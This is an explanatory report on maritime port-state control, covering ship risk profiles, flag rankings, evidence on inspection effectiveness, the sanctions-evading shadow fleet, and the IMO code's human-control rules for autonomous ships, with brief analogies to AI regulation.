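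The memorandum is an agreement between maritime authorities, not a treaty. Its members enforce it through their own laws, and an EU directive makes most of the system compulsory in the EU. At first, each authority aimed to inspect a quarter of the individual ships that called at its ports. UK P&I Club's *New Inspection Regime* (2010) describes the later system, in which members together try to inspect every visiting ship and inspect risky ones more often.

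Other regions copied the model. Latin American authorities signed an agreement in 1992 and Asia-Pacific authorities signed the Tokyo Memorandum in 1993. Similar agreements now cover the Caribbean, the Mediterranean, the Indian Ocean, West and Central Africa, the Black Sea and the Gulf. The United States runs its own programme.

### One inspection, from selection to appeal

Suppose an 18-year-old bulk carrier flying the Comoros flag arrives in Rotterdam. Its operating company and classification society both have average records. Inspectors have never detained the ship.

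The inspectors' database has already given the ship a risk profile by adding up points, and five or more make it high-risk. The table compares the current points, from the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile*, with those in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2009/16/EC* (2024). EU states must apply the directive from 6 July 2027, and the Paris MoU plans to change its own rules on the same day.

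| Risk factor | Points now | Points from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker, gas carrier, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 | 1 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 | 1 |
| Flag with a poor inspection record | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Classification society with a low or very low rating | 1 | 1 |
| Operating company with a low or very low rating | 2 | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in 36 months | 1 | 1 |
| More than six faults in any one inspection in 36 months | 0 | 1 |
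| More than two environmental faults in any one inspection in 36 months | 0 | 1 |

The bulk carrier gets two points for its type, one for its age and two for its flag, so it is high-risk. Inspectors may examine it five months after its last inspection in the region and must do so after six. The period is 10 to 12 months for a standard-risk ship and 24 to 36 months for a low-risk ship. Some events, such as a collision on the way to port, bring an inspection forward whatever the ship's risk profile. A crew member's complaint may also do so if the authority thinks it warrants a visit.

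The inspector starts with the ship's certificates, including the flag state's document setting the minimum crew. They also check whether the crew has corrected any faults from the previous inspection, and walk through the bridge, engine room, living quarters and galley. On many ships the inspection ends there. To go further, the inspector needs "clear grounds", meaning evidence that the ship, its equipment or its crew falls substantially short of a treaty's standards. An expired certificate or a crew that cannot carry out a fire drill would usually be enough. A flag state's certificates therefore carry some weight but are not conclusive.

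Because it is high-risk, the bulk carrier gets an expanded inspection even without clear grounds. Tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships over 12 years old also get one when a periodic inspection is due. An expanded inspection covers a fixed list of risk areas, and the ship must stay in port until the inspection is finished.

Inspectors can find faults that a ship's documents don't show by checking how people use the equipment. In late 2025, Paris MoU inspectors ran a campaign on ballast water, which can carry invasive species between seas. The Paris MoU (2026) reported that most ships had the right plans and certificates, but that treatment systems often did not work properly or crews did not know the procedures. Inspectors would face the same problem with systems that are under human control only on paper.

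The inspector records each fault as a deficiency. The crew may have 14 days, or until the next port, to correct a minor deficiency, but must correct a more serious one before departure. If a deficiency is clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, the inspector detains the ship or stops the dangerous operation. Bad living or working conditions can also justify detention. The inspector does not detain a ship damaged by accident on its way to port if the damage was promptly reported and suitable repairs are being arranged.

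The port authority tells the flag state and the classification society about the detention. It must also publish the ship's name, its operating company and the reasons for the detention. If the ship carries bulk cargo, the authority must also name the charterer who chose the ship. The owner pays for the inspection, and the authority does not release the ship until it receives payment or a guarantee. If the port has no suitable repair yard, the ship may sail to the nearest one. From July 2027, EU ports must refuse entry for at least 12 months to a ship that does not go to the agreed yard.

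Repeated detentions lead to a ban, which the rules call refusal of access. The Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2019) gives the threshold as a third detention within 36 months for ships whose flag is on the Paris MoU's black list, and within 24 months for those whose flag is on the middle, grey list. The new EU directive extends the 24-month rule to ships with the best-rated flags.

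The first ban lasts at least three months, the second at least 12 and the third at least 24. The authorities lift a third ban only if the ship has a well-rated flag and operating company and certificates from a recognised society. If the ship does not meet those conditions after 24 months, the ban becomes permanent. Members issued 19 bans in 2025, according to the Paris MoU (2026).

An owner cannot escape a ban by selling or reflagging the ship, because the ban applies to the ship itself, which keeps its IMO number. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2 The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations* (2025), a British notice to shipowners, states that the terms of a ban stay the same under a new owner or flag. A ban on an AI company would be much easier to escape if the owner could move the software to a new company.

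The owner can appeal against a detention or a ban, but the order stays in force during the appeal. An owner who claims compensation for undue delay has to prove that the delay was undue. These rules are hard on an owner whose ship was detained by mistake, but if an appeal suspended the order, a dangerous ship could leave before anyone heard the case.

### No more favourable treatment

Port inspections would achieve less if owners could escape a treaty's standards by registering their ships in a state that had never joined it. Several maritime treaties prevent this with a "no more favourable treatment" clause, which requires member states to hold ships from non-member states to the same standards in their ports. The clause appears in Article 5(4) of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, and in Article X(5) of STCW, which covers seafarers' training, certificates and watchkeeping.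 Article V(7) of the Maritime Labour Convention has a similar clause. The Paris Memorandum repeats the rule for all the treaties its members enforce.

A treaty cannot normally bind a state that has not joined it, so the clause places the duty on the port state, which has joined and has authority over ships in its ports. The flag state can stay outside the treaty, but its ships must meet the standard when they visit a member's port.

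A flag state might refuse to join the Maritime Labour Convention so that owners can ignore its limits on working hours. If an owner registers a ship there and sends it to Rotterdam, Dutch inspectors still apply the limits because the Netherlands has joined. The ship also has no certificate under the convention, so the Paris rules require a more detailed inspection. The owner has the same duty as before, and the ship spends longer in port. In SuperyachtNews' *No more favourable treatment*, Dick Welsh, director of the Isle of Man Ship Registry, calls the principle in the title "the absolute building block to safe shipping".

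The clause still leaves some gaps. A port state can apply it only under treaties it has joined, so the owner keeps the advantage on routes between non-members. Inspectors also have some discretion to accept other documents from a non-member's ship if its condition and crew are compatible with the treaty's aims.

Port-state control has a larger gap where a treaty leaves a matter to the flag state, such as crew size. Inspectors normally check the crew against the minimum set by the flag state. They can detain a ship that is two officers short of that minimum, but have much less scope to object if the minimum itself is too low. An owner can therefore still gain by choosing a flag with lenient crewing rules. A similar inspection clause for autonomous systems could enforce a human-control rule only if the treaty itself specified how much supervision is enough.

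### How the Paris MoU ranks flags

Every year the Paris MoU puts flags on a white, grey or black list, using three years of inspections. The current lists cover 2023 to 2025 and apply from 1 July 2026 to 6 July 2027. Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) gives the formula, which produces two limits for each flag with at least 30 inspections:

black limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

white limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

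N is the number of inspections and p is the allowed detention rate, which the Paris MoU sets at 7%. The value of z is 1.645, for 95% certainty. The square-root term allows for the possibility that a flag with few inspections has several detentions by chance. A flag goes on the black list if its detentions exceed the black limit and on the white list if they are below the white limit. Flags in between are on the grey list.

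For a flag with 100 inspections, the expected number of detentions is 100 × 0.07 = 7. The square root of 7 × 0.93 is about 2.55, and multiplying by 1.645 gives 4.2. The black limit is 7 + 0.5 + 4.2 = 11.7, and the white limit is 7 − 0.5 − 4.2 = 2.3. The flag is on the black list if it has 12 or more detentions, the grey list if it has 3 to 11, and the white list if it has 2 or fewer.

A flag's rating depends heavily on how many inspections its ships have had. A flag with 5 detentions in 100 inspections is grey, but one with 50 in 1,000 is white, because the larger sample is better evidence that the true rate is below 7%. A flag with fewer than 50 inspections cannot reach the white list even with no detentions, because its white limit is below zero. This statistical caution disadvantages small registers with good ships.

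The Paris MoU grades the flags on its black list by repeating the calculation with an allowed detention rate of 10%, then 13%, and so on. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists ten flags on the black list. Palau had 60 detentions in 517 inspections, above its limit of 46 but below the limit of about 63 at a 10% rate. It counts as medium risk, and its ships get one point in their risk profile. Belize had 35 detentions in 259 inspections, just above its 10% limit of about 34, so its ships get two points. The Comoros, Tanzania and Cameroon are in the worst group. Tanzania had 59 detentions in 205 inspections, or 29%.

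The 7% yardstick is generous, since inspectors detained ships in 4.18% of inspections in 2025. From July 2027, the Paris MoU will change how it rates flags. Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* describes the new method for classification societies as consistent with the one for flags. A detention rate below the overall average gets a high rating, and a rate at least twice the average gets a low one. At the 2025 average, a flag with 100 inspections would be rated high with up to 4 detentions and low with 9 or more. Classification societies with few inspections will have separate criteria, so that a single detention does not give them a low rating. The EU directive also calls for fair treatment of flags with small fleets.

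A flag's rating depends on which of its ships visit a region. Seven of the ten flags on the Paris black list are also on the lowest of the three lists in Tokyo MOU's *Flag Performance List*, which suggests that both systems are detecting real problems. Sierra Leone, however, is on the Paris grey list, with 10 detentions in 172 inspections, and on Tokyo's lowest list, with 163 detentions in 1,197 inspections. An owner or insurer who looked only at the Paris figures would misjudge the Sierra Leonean fleet.

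### Why owners have a reason to choose a better flag

The ranking affects owners because it counts toward a ship's risk profile. If the 18-year-old bulk carrier moved from the Comoros to a white-list flag, it would have three points instead of five and become a standard-risk ship. Inspectors would then have to examine it once a year instead of twice. It would also be standard-risk under Palau's flag, with four points, so under the current points system an owner does not always gain more by moving to the very best flag.

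The best ships have more to gain from the white list. A ship is low-risk only if it has a white-list flag, its flag state has undergone an IMO audit, the companies behind it are highly rated, and it has had no detentions in three years and no more than five deficiencies in any inspection. If it visits the region regularly, such a ship might have two compulsory inspections in six years, while an equally good ship with a grey-list flag would have six. Owners of good ships therefore have a reason to leave a badly rated register. When they do, the register has a worse fleet and probably gets a worse rating.

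Whether additional inspections outweigh the savings from a cheap flag depends on the cost of delay. In an invented example, a lax flag saves an owner 40,000 dollars a year and the ship earns 15,000 dollars a day. A four-day detention would cost 60,000 dollars in lost earnings before repairs and inspection fees, which is more than the flag saves in a year. But if the lax flag raised the chance of such a detention by only 10 percentage points a year, the expected loss would be 6,000 dollars and the owner would still save money. The additional inspections therefore matter most to owners whose ships are likely to fail them.

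Registries also follow the rankings closely. *Sierra Leone Flag moves closer to Paris MoU White List*, in Ship Management International, reported that Sierra Leone's registry had calculated that four fewer detentions would have put it on the Paris white list. The registry also said it had strengthened its technical checks. The formula confirms the figure, since Sierra Leone's limit for the white list is just above 6 detentions. The registry has an interest in presenting its progress well, but a public count of detentions gives it a specific target.

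The point values that take effect in July 2027 will slightly weaken this incentive for some ships. The bulk carrier will get one point for its type instead of two, so it will have four points and be standard-risk even with a low-rated flag. It will become high-risk if it also has, for instance, more than six deficiencies in one inspection. The new system gives more weight to a ship's own record, which is fairer to a careful owner but reduces the penalty for choosing a low-rated flag.

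### What port-state control depends on

Port-state control relies on shared standards. The Paris Memorandum lists the treaties that inspectors apply, which cover matters from lifeboats to working hours. Without these treaties, each port would enforce its own rules, and a ship could pass inspection in Antwerp but fail in Hamburg. Flag states would also have better grounds to complain that a port was inventing requirements.

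Inspectors also need a shared record. The European Maritime Safety Agency in Lisbon hosts the Paris MoU's database, THETIS, which recalculates each ship's risk profile daily. A Spanish inspector can see that a ship was detained in Poland last year, even if it has since changed its name and flag.

The memorandum requires port inspectors to have suitable qualifications or seagoing experience, and at least a year as a flag-state inspector or in equivalent field training. They may not have a commercial interest in the port or the ship, or work for the organisations that issue ships' certificates. This keeps them independent of the private companies that many open registries rely on for their own checks.

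Ports also compete for business, so a lenient port could attract ships from a strict one, much as a lenient flag does. The Paris Memorandum's preamble mentions the need to avoid distorting this competition, and each member commits to a yearly share of the region's inspections, which makes it harder for owners to shop for a lenient port. An authority cannot join as a full member if its flag had an above-average detention rate in any of the previous three years.

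Cargo ships have to come to port to load and unload, or they cannot earn money, and most owners want access to large markets such as Europe. But a ship can avoid strict ports, and the Paris MoU acknowledged in May 2026 that its inspections cannot deal with ships that intentionally stay away.

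## Whether port inspections worked, and which ships escape them

Port inspectors carried out more than 77,400 inspections worldwide in 2025 and recorded 184,738 deficiencies, according to RightShip's *The Inspection Iceberg*. They detained ships in 3.6% of those inspections, and a detained ship lost 5.6 days on average. It is hard to tell whether inspections make shipping safer, because nobody can observe an accident that an inspection prevented, and inspectors deliberately board the ships they expect to be in poor condition.

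### Why detention rates mislead

Paris MoU inspectors found deficiencies in 9,879 of their 16,474 inspections in 2025 and ordered 688 detentions, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* (2026). The detention rate has risen for two years, from 3.81% in 2023 to 4.18% in 2025, but it was slightly higher in 2022, at 4.25%. The Paris MoU cited the recent rise as a reason for the changes it is making to its system. It also reports that bans rose to 19 in 2025, after several years of relatively low figures.

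The Asia-Pacific figures vary more. The table uses data from Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

| Year | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 31,407 | 1,153 | 3.67% |
| 2019 | 31,372 | 983 | 3.13% |
| 2021 | 22,732 | 526 | 2.31% |
| 2023 | 30,887 | 1,334 | 4.32% |
| 2025 | 35,546 | 1,255 | 3.53% |

The pandemic kept inspectors off many ships, which distorts any comparison that starts in that period. Ships probably did not improve greatly by 2021 and then become almost twice as bad in two years. The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet* reports a rise of about 70% in detentions over five years, a figure from the safety-equipment supplier Survitec. In the Tokyo region, detentions in 2025 were 155% above their 2020 level but only 28% above their 2019 level, and inspections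 had grown by 13% since 2019.

A larger problem is selection bias, because inspectors do not choose ships at random. Suppose 1,000 ships visit a port and 100 of them are bad enough to detain. Inspectors who board 200 ships at random will detain about 20, a rate of 10%. If a better database helps them find 80 of the bad ships among the 200 they board, the rate rises to 40%, although the visiting ships are the same. In 2025, high-risk ships made up 41% of the Tokyo authorities' inspections.

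A change in the detention rate is therefore weak evidence that ships have become safer or less safe. WorldPorts' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* nevertheless claims that a falling casualty rate and its strong correlation with the detention rate have "proved" the Tokyo system's success. Both rates could fall because owners scrapped old ships, even if inspections had no effect.

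### Fewer faults at the next inspection

One way around the problem is to follow the same ship over time. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, used 4,080 records from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. A ship's age, type and flag were significant predictors in their models. In the 874 repeat inspections they examined, the number of reported deficiencies was 63% lower than at the previous inspection.

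Inspections surely caused part of that fall. An owner who has to repair a fire pump before the ship may sail will usually still have a working pump a year later. But the records cover only ships that inspectors boarded, so we cannot tell from them how uninspected ships changed over the same period. Chance could also produce a fall. Suppose every ship averages four deficiencies but varies between two and six from week to week. If inspectors return mainly to ships that had six, they will find about four the next time, a drop of a third, even if the inspection changed nothing. Adjusting for age and flag does not remove this effect.

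In *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*, Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010) tested whether ships tend to have the same kind of fault from one inspection to the next. Of 42,071 inspections by Indian Ocean authorities from 2002 to 2009, they used the 28,330 that they could compare with the same ship's previous inspection. After allowing for the ship's age and type, a safety or fire fault at the previous inspection raised the chance of another by about 17 percentage points. The figure was about 16 points for structural faults and for faults in living and working conditions. Management faults did not persist to a significant degree.

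The two results are compatible, because a ship can have fewer faults than before and still be worse than other ships. Ships aged 25 or more were especially likely to repeat safety and fire faults, which Mejia and colleagues attribute to the higher cost of repairing old ships. Inspections often seem to get the listed faults repaired without changing how owners maintain their ships. This comparison covers only ships that inspectors chose at least twice, so it measures how persistent faults are but doesn't show what would have happened without inspections.

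### Effects on accidents

Accident records are a better test than detentions, which depend on the inspector's own decisions. Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, combined 183,819 inspections from several regions with six years of accident records from three sources. They used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the chance of an event. They could measure an effect of inspections on very serious casualties, which include lost ships, deaths and severe pollution, but not on less serious ones.

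Oddly, the effect appears only for the rarest accidents. Minor accidents may depend more on mistakes in crowded waters than on the ship's condition, or owners may report them less reliably. Selection bias probably makes any benefit harder to detect, because inspectors board riskier ships, which would tend to have more accidents even if inspections helped somewhat. The regression can correct for this only to the extent that the data include what made a ship look risky.

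Ships also undergo private inspections. Oil companies, for example, send their own inspectors to check a tanker before hiring it, and the tanker may be safe because of those inspections. Knapp and Franses (2008), in *Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections*, tried to separate the effect of this private vetting from the effects of detention, the deficiencies found, the inspecting region and the time between inspections.

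Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp (2011), in *Ship inspection strategies*, combined records of more than 400,000 ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007 with data on official inspections, industry inspections and casualties. The arrivals include visits when no inspector boarded the ship, so inspected and uninspected visits can be compared, which the Swedish records don't allow. They concluded that authorities could improve safety considerably by giving more weight to accident risk when choosing which ships to inspect.

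Port authorities mostly define a risky ship as one they are likely to detain. In later work with Knapp, Heij questioned whether these are also the ships most likely to have accidents, and tested four ways of combining detention risk with accident risk. *Improved strategies for the maritime industry to target vessels for inspection* (Knapp and Heij, 2019) estimates that its method would miss 14 to 27% fewer of the ships that later have an incident than random selection would. Random selection is a low standard, so it is hard to predict which ships will have accidents, even with data on the world fleet.

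In *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011) matched more than half a million arrivals with the insured values of ships, cargoes and liabilities. They estimated that an inspection saved an average of 70,000 to 190,000 dollars, depending on the type of ship, but the median was only 20,000 to 45,000, so most of the benefit came from a minority of inspections. Savings were higher for older and larger ships.

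That supports fewer, better-chosen inspections. *Econometric analysis of ship life cycles* (Bijwaard and Knapp, 2008) had already recommended this, along with more attention to whether owners correct the faults. Together, the accident studies are reasonable evidence that port inspections prevent some of the worst accidents. However, the studies are not independent, because Sabine Knapp worked on all of them, and most use data from before 2010.

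### Other reasons ships became safer

The insurer Allianz counted more than 200 large ships lost each year in the early 1990s and 27 in 2024. Port inspectors can't be credited with the whole decline, because several other things changed in the same decades.

The biggest drop in large tanker spills came while the Paris system was just starting and before the Tokyo system existed. ITOPF, a tanker owners' body that advises on spills, counted an average of 24.5 large spills a year in the 1970s, 9.4 in the 1980s, 7.7 in the 1990s and 1.8 in the 2010s. The biggest drop also came before double hulls, which put a second layer of steel between the cargo and the sea. The main pollution treaty began requiring them on new tankers in 1993, and most single-hulled tankers had gone by 2010. Double hulls could explain part of the later fall in spills, but not why fewer cargo ships sank.

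Newer ships had better navigation equipment, and from 1998 a treaty required shipping companies to run a documented safety system. Classification societies tightened their surveys of old hulls in the 1990s. Insurers and banks also became more selective, partly by reading the detention records that port authorities publish, so their effect cannot be neatly separated from that of the inspections. Studies that compare individual ships over the same years are therefore more reliable than trends, though they too can miss differences between owners.

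### Strict and lenient ports

A ship's chance of detention depends on where it calls. *The Global View on Port State Control* (Knapp and Franses, 2006) compared several inspection systems and found that differences in detention reflected the port state and how it treated deficiencies, not necessarily the ship's age, size, flag or owner.

Raw detention rates are consistent with this but harder to interpret. The American authorities detained ships in 0.85% of 8,999 examinations in 2025, according to U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026). That is about a fifth of the Paris rate, but the two regimes inspect different ships, and owners may prepare more carefully for an American inspection. IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* gives a rate of 9.07% for the Black Sea, apparently counted per ship rather than per inspection. Counted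 per ship, the Tokyo rate would be 6.3% instead of 3.53%.

Inspectors in different countries also record different kinds of deficiencies. In the Indian Ocean data, a deficiency found in Australia was 9 percentage points more likely to concern safety and fire equipment than one found in most other countries, and 7 points less likely to concern the ship's structure. Mejia and colleagues call this puzzling and suggest that each authority has its own priorities.

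Owners can take advantage of such differences. The cargo usually determines the port, but the owner decides which ship to send. An owner with ten ships can put the four best on European routes and keep the rest where inspections are lighter. European results would then improve even though the fleet had not. Sierra Leone's record is much worse in Asia than in Europe, which could be because owners do this or because inspectors in Asia are stricter. The evidence that ports differ is stronger than the evidence that owners choose ships this way.

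### How the shadow fleet stays outside

The shadow fleet has largely left the trade subject to port inspections. It consists of ageing tankers with hidden ownership, doubtful insurance and changing or false flags, and mainly carries sanctioned oil. Iran and Venezuela used such ships first. The fleet grew rapidly after December 2022, when the EU banned most seaborne imports of Russian crude and the G7 countries forbade their companies to ship or insure Russian oil sold above a price cap. Traders who wanted to sell above the cap needed tankers that could operate without Western services.

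A typical ship starts on a large, reputable register. When it is 15 or 20 years old, a broker sells it to a company with no history, often in Dubai, Hong Kong or the Seychelles. When the United States, Britain or the EU puts the ship on a sanctions list, its register removes it. The owner then renames the ship and moves it to a smaller register that makes fewer checks, such as Gabon's or the Comoros'. If that register also comes under pressure and removes the ship, the owner may repeat the process or stop registering it.

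An unregistered ship sails under a false flag to look registered. Some crews broadcast the name of a country that never registered the ship. Others carry certificates from a fake register, which may have a convincing website but no connection with the government it claims to represent. The practice predates the Russian sanctions. The Democratic Republic of the Congo told IMO in 2017 that about 73 vessels were using its flag fraudulently, according to IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*. Later cases concerned Fiji, the Maldives, Micronesia, Nauru, Samoa, Tanzania and Vanuatu.

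Falsely flagged ships have since become much more common. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, which tracks Russian oil exports, counted 113 shadow tankers that used a false flag at some point in the first nine months of 2025. The maritime intelligence company Windward counted 290 tankers broadcasting fraudulent flags in its report on the first quarter of 2026 (Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* (2026)). IMO's legal committee heard in April 2026 of 529 falsely flagged ships of all kinds over the past year (PortCalls' *IMO Legal Committee approves new ship registration guidelines* (2026)). These counts cover different ships and periods, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but IMO's committee also noted an increase. Recent false flags include those of Aruba, Benin, the Comoros, Gambia, Guinea, Guyana, Sint Maarten and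 landlocked Malawi.

These ships load in Russia, Iran or Venezuela and unload mostly in China and India, sometimes after passing the oil to another tanker at sea to disguise its origin. Chinese authorities carried out 9,894 ship inspections in 2025, more than a quarter of the Tokyo total, and Russian authorities carried out 869. But Western sanctions are not law in China or India, which want the oil, and Russia needs to export its own, so inspectors in these countries have little reason to look closely at a tanker's papers.

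Some doubtful flags do appear in the inspection records. Gambian-flagged ships had the highest detention rate in the Tokyo region in 2025, at 32%. A fraudulent register has issued papers in the name of Sint Maarten, which is also on the Tokyo MOU's list of flags with above-average detention rates. Sharing such findings has become harder because the direct link between the Tokyo database, which is in Moscow, and the Paris database is suspended. Both organisations still supply data to a public website.

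### What states did in 2025 and 2026

#### Pressure on registers

Sanctioning governments first pressed registers to remove the ships. Panama changed its rules in October 2024 so it could cancel sanctioned ships' registrations faster. In July 2025 Britain imposed sanctions on Intershipping Services, the private company in the United Arab Emirates that ran Gabon's register. Gambia removed 72 tankers from its register in November 2025 because of fraudulent certificates.

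The registers removed many ships, but few of those ships stopped trading. Some took false flags, which helps explain why the counts rose while registers became stricter. Dozens of others moved to Russia's own register, which gives them a genuine flag and a government willing to protect them. IMO's 2026 registration guidelines may help honest registers detect false papers, and its database now marks a ship as falsely flagged when the country concerned confirms that it never registered the ship. IMO acknowledged when it issued the guidelines that no binding international framework regulates registration.

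#### Checks on insurance

An international convention requires any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil to have insurance against pollution damage. Several countries around the Baltic and the English Channel now radio passing tankers to ask for proof of this insurance, even if they are not coming into port. Sweden extended its questions to all passing ships from July 2025. Governments can use a refusal or a suspicious answer as grounds for adding the ship to a sanctions list.

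An insurance certificate may be worthless. Norwegian police investigated a company, Ro Marine, that had sold fake insurance papers to shadow tankers. The Tokyo authorities have agreed to run an inspection campaign on insurance certificates, as the Paris authorities already have. In a port, an inspector can call the insurer and hold the ship until somebody answers. But a coastguard officer questioning a passing ship by radio has to let it continue, because a ship does not lose its right of innocent passage merely by giving unsatisfactory answers.

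#### Boarding ships without a nationality

Flying a false flag can expose a ship to boarding. UNCLOS allows a warship to board a foreign ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it has no nationality, and a ship that switches between flags for convenience may count as having none. In January 2026, fourteen European coastal states warned that they might treat such ships in the Baltic and the North Sea as stateless.

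In April 2025 Estonia stopped the tanker *Kiwala*, which was heading for the Russian port of Ust-Luga and claimed a Djibouti flag that Estonia considered invalid. Inspectors found 40 deficiencies and held the ship for about two weeks, until the owner corrected the main ones and arranged valid registration. In September French forces boarded the same ship off France's Atlantic coast. It was now called the *Boracay*, claimed the flag of Benin and was carrying Russian oil to India. Prosecutors charged the captain with refusing to obey orders, and the ship sailed on within days. France had more effect in January 2026, when it diverted the tanker *Grinch* to a port near Marseille and held it for about three weeks. It released the ship after the owner paid a penalty of several million euros.

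Boarding can also be dangerous. When Estonia tried to stop the tanker *Jaguar* in May 2025, a Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace and the ship continued to Russia. The United States has used more force, seizing the *Skipper*, which was falsely flying Guyana's flag, off Venezuela in December 2025. It then chased the *Bella 1* across the Atlantic for over two weeks, while the crew painted a Russian flag on the hull and Russia added the ship to its register under a new name. American forces seized it in January 2026, arguing that it had been stateless when they first tried to board. Russia objected that no state may use force against a ship properly registered in another.

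The legal objection to such seizures is serious. UNCLOS allows a warship to board a stateless ship to check its papers, but doesn't specify what may follow. Some lawyers think any state may then seize the ship, because no flag state has a right to complain. Others think the boarding state may do so only if the ship has broken a law and the state has some connection with the offence. European governments have mostly acted on the narrower view, which explains why many of these ships were soon back at sea.

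National courts have been cautious too. In December 2024, Finland boarded the *Eagle S*, a tanker flagged in the Cook Islands, on suspicion that it had cut undersea cables with its anchor. A Helsinki court dismissed the criminal case in October 2025 because it considered the damage a navigational incident, for which UNCLOS gives jurisdiction to the flag state or the crew's home countries. Germany confiscated the *Eventin*, which had lost power and drifted off the German coast with about 100,000 tonnes of Russian oil. Germany's highest tax court suspended the confiscation in December 2025, partly because a ship that arrives in distress does not enter voluntarily.

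#### Sanctions on individual ships

By the end of 2025 the EU had listed nearly 600 ships. It bars these ships from entering EU ports or buying services from EU companies. Britain and the United States have long lists of their own. A listing, like a port ban, still applies if the ship changes its name or flag. Sanctions can also affect a ship that never visits the sanctioning country, if ports and buyers elsewhere fear losing access to Western banks.

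In January 2025 the Shandong Port Group, which runs many of the Chinese terminals that receive Iranian and Russian oil, banned tankers under American sanctions. In September the Indian company Adani banned tankers under American, British or EU sanctions from its ports. The *Noble Walker* was carrying Russian crude to an Adani port, so it diverted to Vadinar, another Indian port, and unloaded there.

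China and Russia object that these measures lack UN Security Council approval and do not bind other countries. Another objection is that a listed tanker loses access to good insurers, surveyors and repair yards, so it may become more dangerous while still passing the coasts of the countries that listed it.

### When inspection works and when a separate trade forms

Port inspection works best on ships that need many ports. A container ship that calls at Rotterdam, Singapore and Los Angeles in the same year cannot avoid every strict authority, and one long detention can lose its owner a customer. Neighbouring ports must apply roughly the same standard, or the owner can switch to a more lenient port nearby, as with the *Noble Walker*. Inspectors also need a way to identify the ship that the owner cannot change, such as its IMO number.

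Much of the pressure on ordinary shipowners comes from businesses that never board the ship. A bank wants valid insurance, the insurer wants a recognised classification society, and the cargo owner wants a clean inspection record. An owner who loses one of these soon has trouble with the others. The shadow trade has replaced most of these businesses with its own sellers, insurers and buyers.

A separate trade is possible when neither the seller nor the buyer needs the strict ports and the profit is enough to pay for the ships. Suppose an old tanker costs 35 million dollars and earns its owner 3 million more per voyage carrying sanctioned oil than ordinary cargo (these figures are invented). At six voyages a year, the extra profit covers the price of the ship in about two years. In the relocation test, a ship that works only in this trade has no profit at stake in the strict market, so a threat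 to exclude it has no effect. Only measures applied to the ship at sea, to the buyer or at the port of unloading can still reduce the owner's profit.

Excluding ships from ports can add to the trade that escapes inspection. The owner of a ship under a temporary port ban has a reason to improve it, because the ship can return. A tanker on a sanctions list may have no realistic way back, so its owner has little reason to pay for repairs that only a European inspector would demand. Authorities can limit this problem by stating what an excluded owner must do to return, but they can offer little to an owner whose whole business is carrying the forbidden cargo.

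## Crewless ships as a test of human-control rules under the flag system

In May 2026 the IMO adopted a code for cargo ships that can operate without a crew. The code includes a human-control rule and leaves each flag state to approve the ships on its register. An owner could therefore register a ship in the state that requires the least human supervision, much as owners already choose flags for their crewing rules.

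### What the MASS Code asks of the human master

The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* covers cargo ships that can operate to some degree without human interaction. It applies to ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, and only where the flag state considers existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

IMO's earlier work sorted such ships into four degrees of autonomy. The first was a crewed ship with some automated functions, and the second was a remotely controlled ship with seafarers aboard. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* describes degree three as a remotely controlled ship and degree four as a fully autonomous one. The Code drops these degrees and treats each function separately, because a ship might steer itself across an ocean and then have a person in an office steer it into port. Software may supervise other software,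 and the owner must document whether a human or software performs each function, who or what supervises it, and from where.

The Code still requires every ship to have a human master who is responsible for it and has the means to intervene. An owner therefore cannot appoint an AI system as master, whereas the Delaware draft would allow an AI system to be a company's manager. The master may work from a remote operations centre on land, and the Code does not specify which country the centre must be in.

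Most of these duties put the master on the loop. Masters and remote operators must be able to understand the system's output, supervise it and override it. The override has to be simple, independent of the system it controls and immediately effective. One provision puts the master in the loop, because under it the navigation system should not be able to use or change a voyage plan until the master has approved it.

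The Code requires the people in charge to be "always able and prepared" to take over, but it does not list moments when they must. The flag state approves limits on the weather, traffic and area in which the ship may operate. If the ship goes outside those limits, it must enter a planned fallback state, which might mean stopping or anchoring. It may also have to do this if it loses its connection to the centre. A remote master has no control while the connection is down, so safety then depends on how well the designers chose the fallback.

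Under the provision, the master should be aboard if anyone else is. This protects the crew, but it gives an owner who wants the master ashore a reason to remove the last two or three seafarers. Read literally, the provision would also require a master aboard whenever a harbour pilot or inspector boards, which the drafters probably did not intend.

Naming a master may provide only nominal human control. Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, warns of a "capability gap", in which the master is responsible but lacks the information, time, authority or means to act. The Code addresses this gap better than most human-control rules do, because it covers alerts, fatigue, connection quality and handovers between masters. However, it sets no limit on how many ships one master may command at once.

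### Flag approval and the timetable for binding rules

The owner or builder takes the ship through five steps with the flag state: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The flag state may issue a provisional certificate for testing within a set period and area. It then certifies the ship, or has a classification society do so, and separately certifies each remote centre for each ship the centre operates. The standard throughout is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

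A ship's certificate lapses when the ship changes flag, and the new flag state should issue another only when it is "fully satisfied" that the ship complies. This prevents an owner from getting approval under a strict flag and carrying it to a lax one, but a lax flag state can still accept a ship that a strict one has refused.

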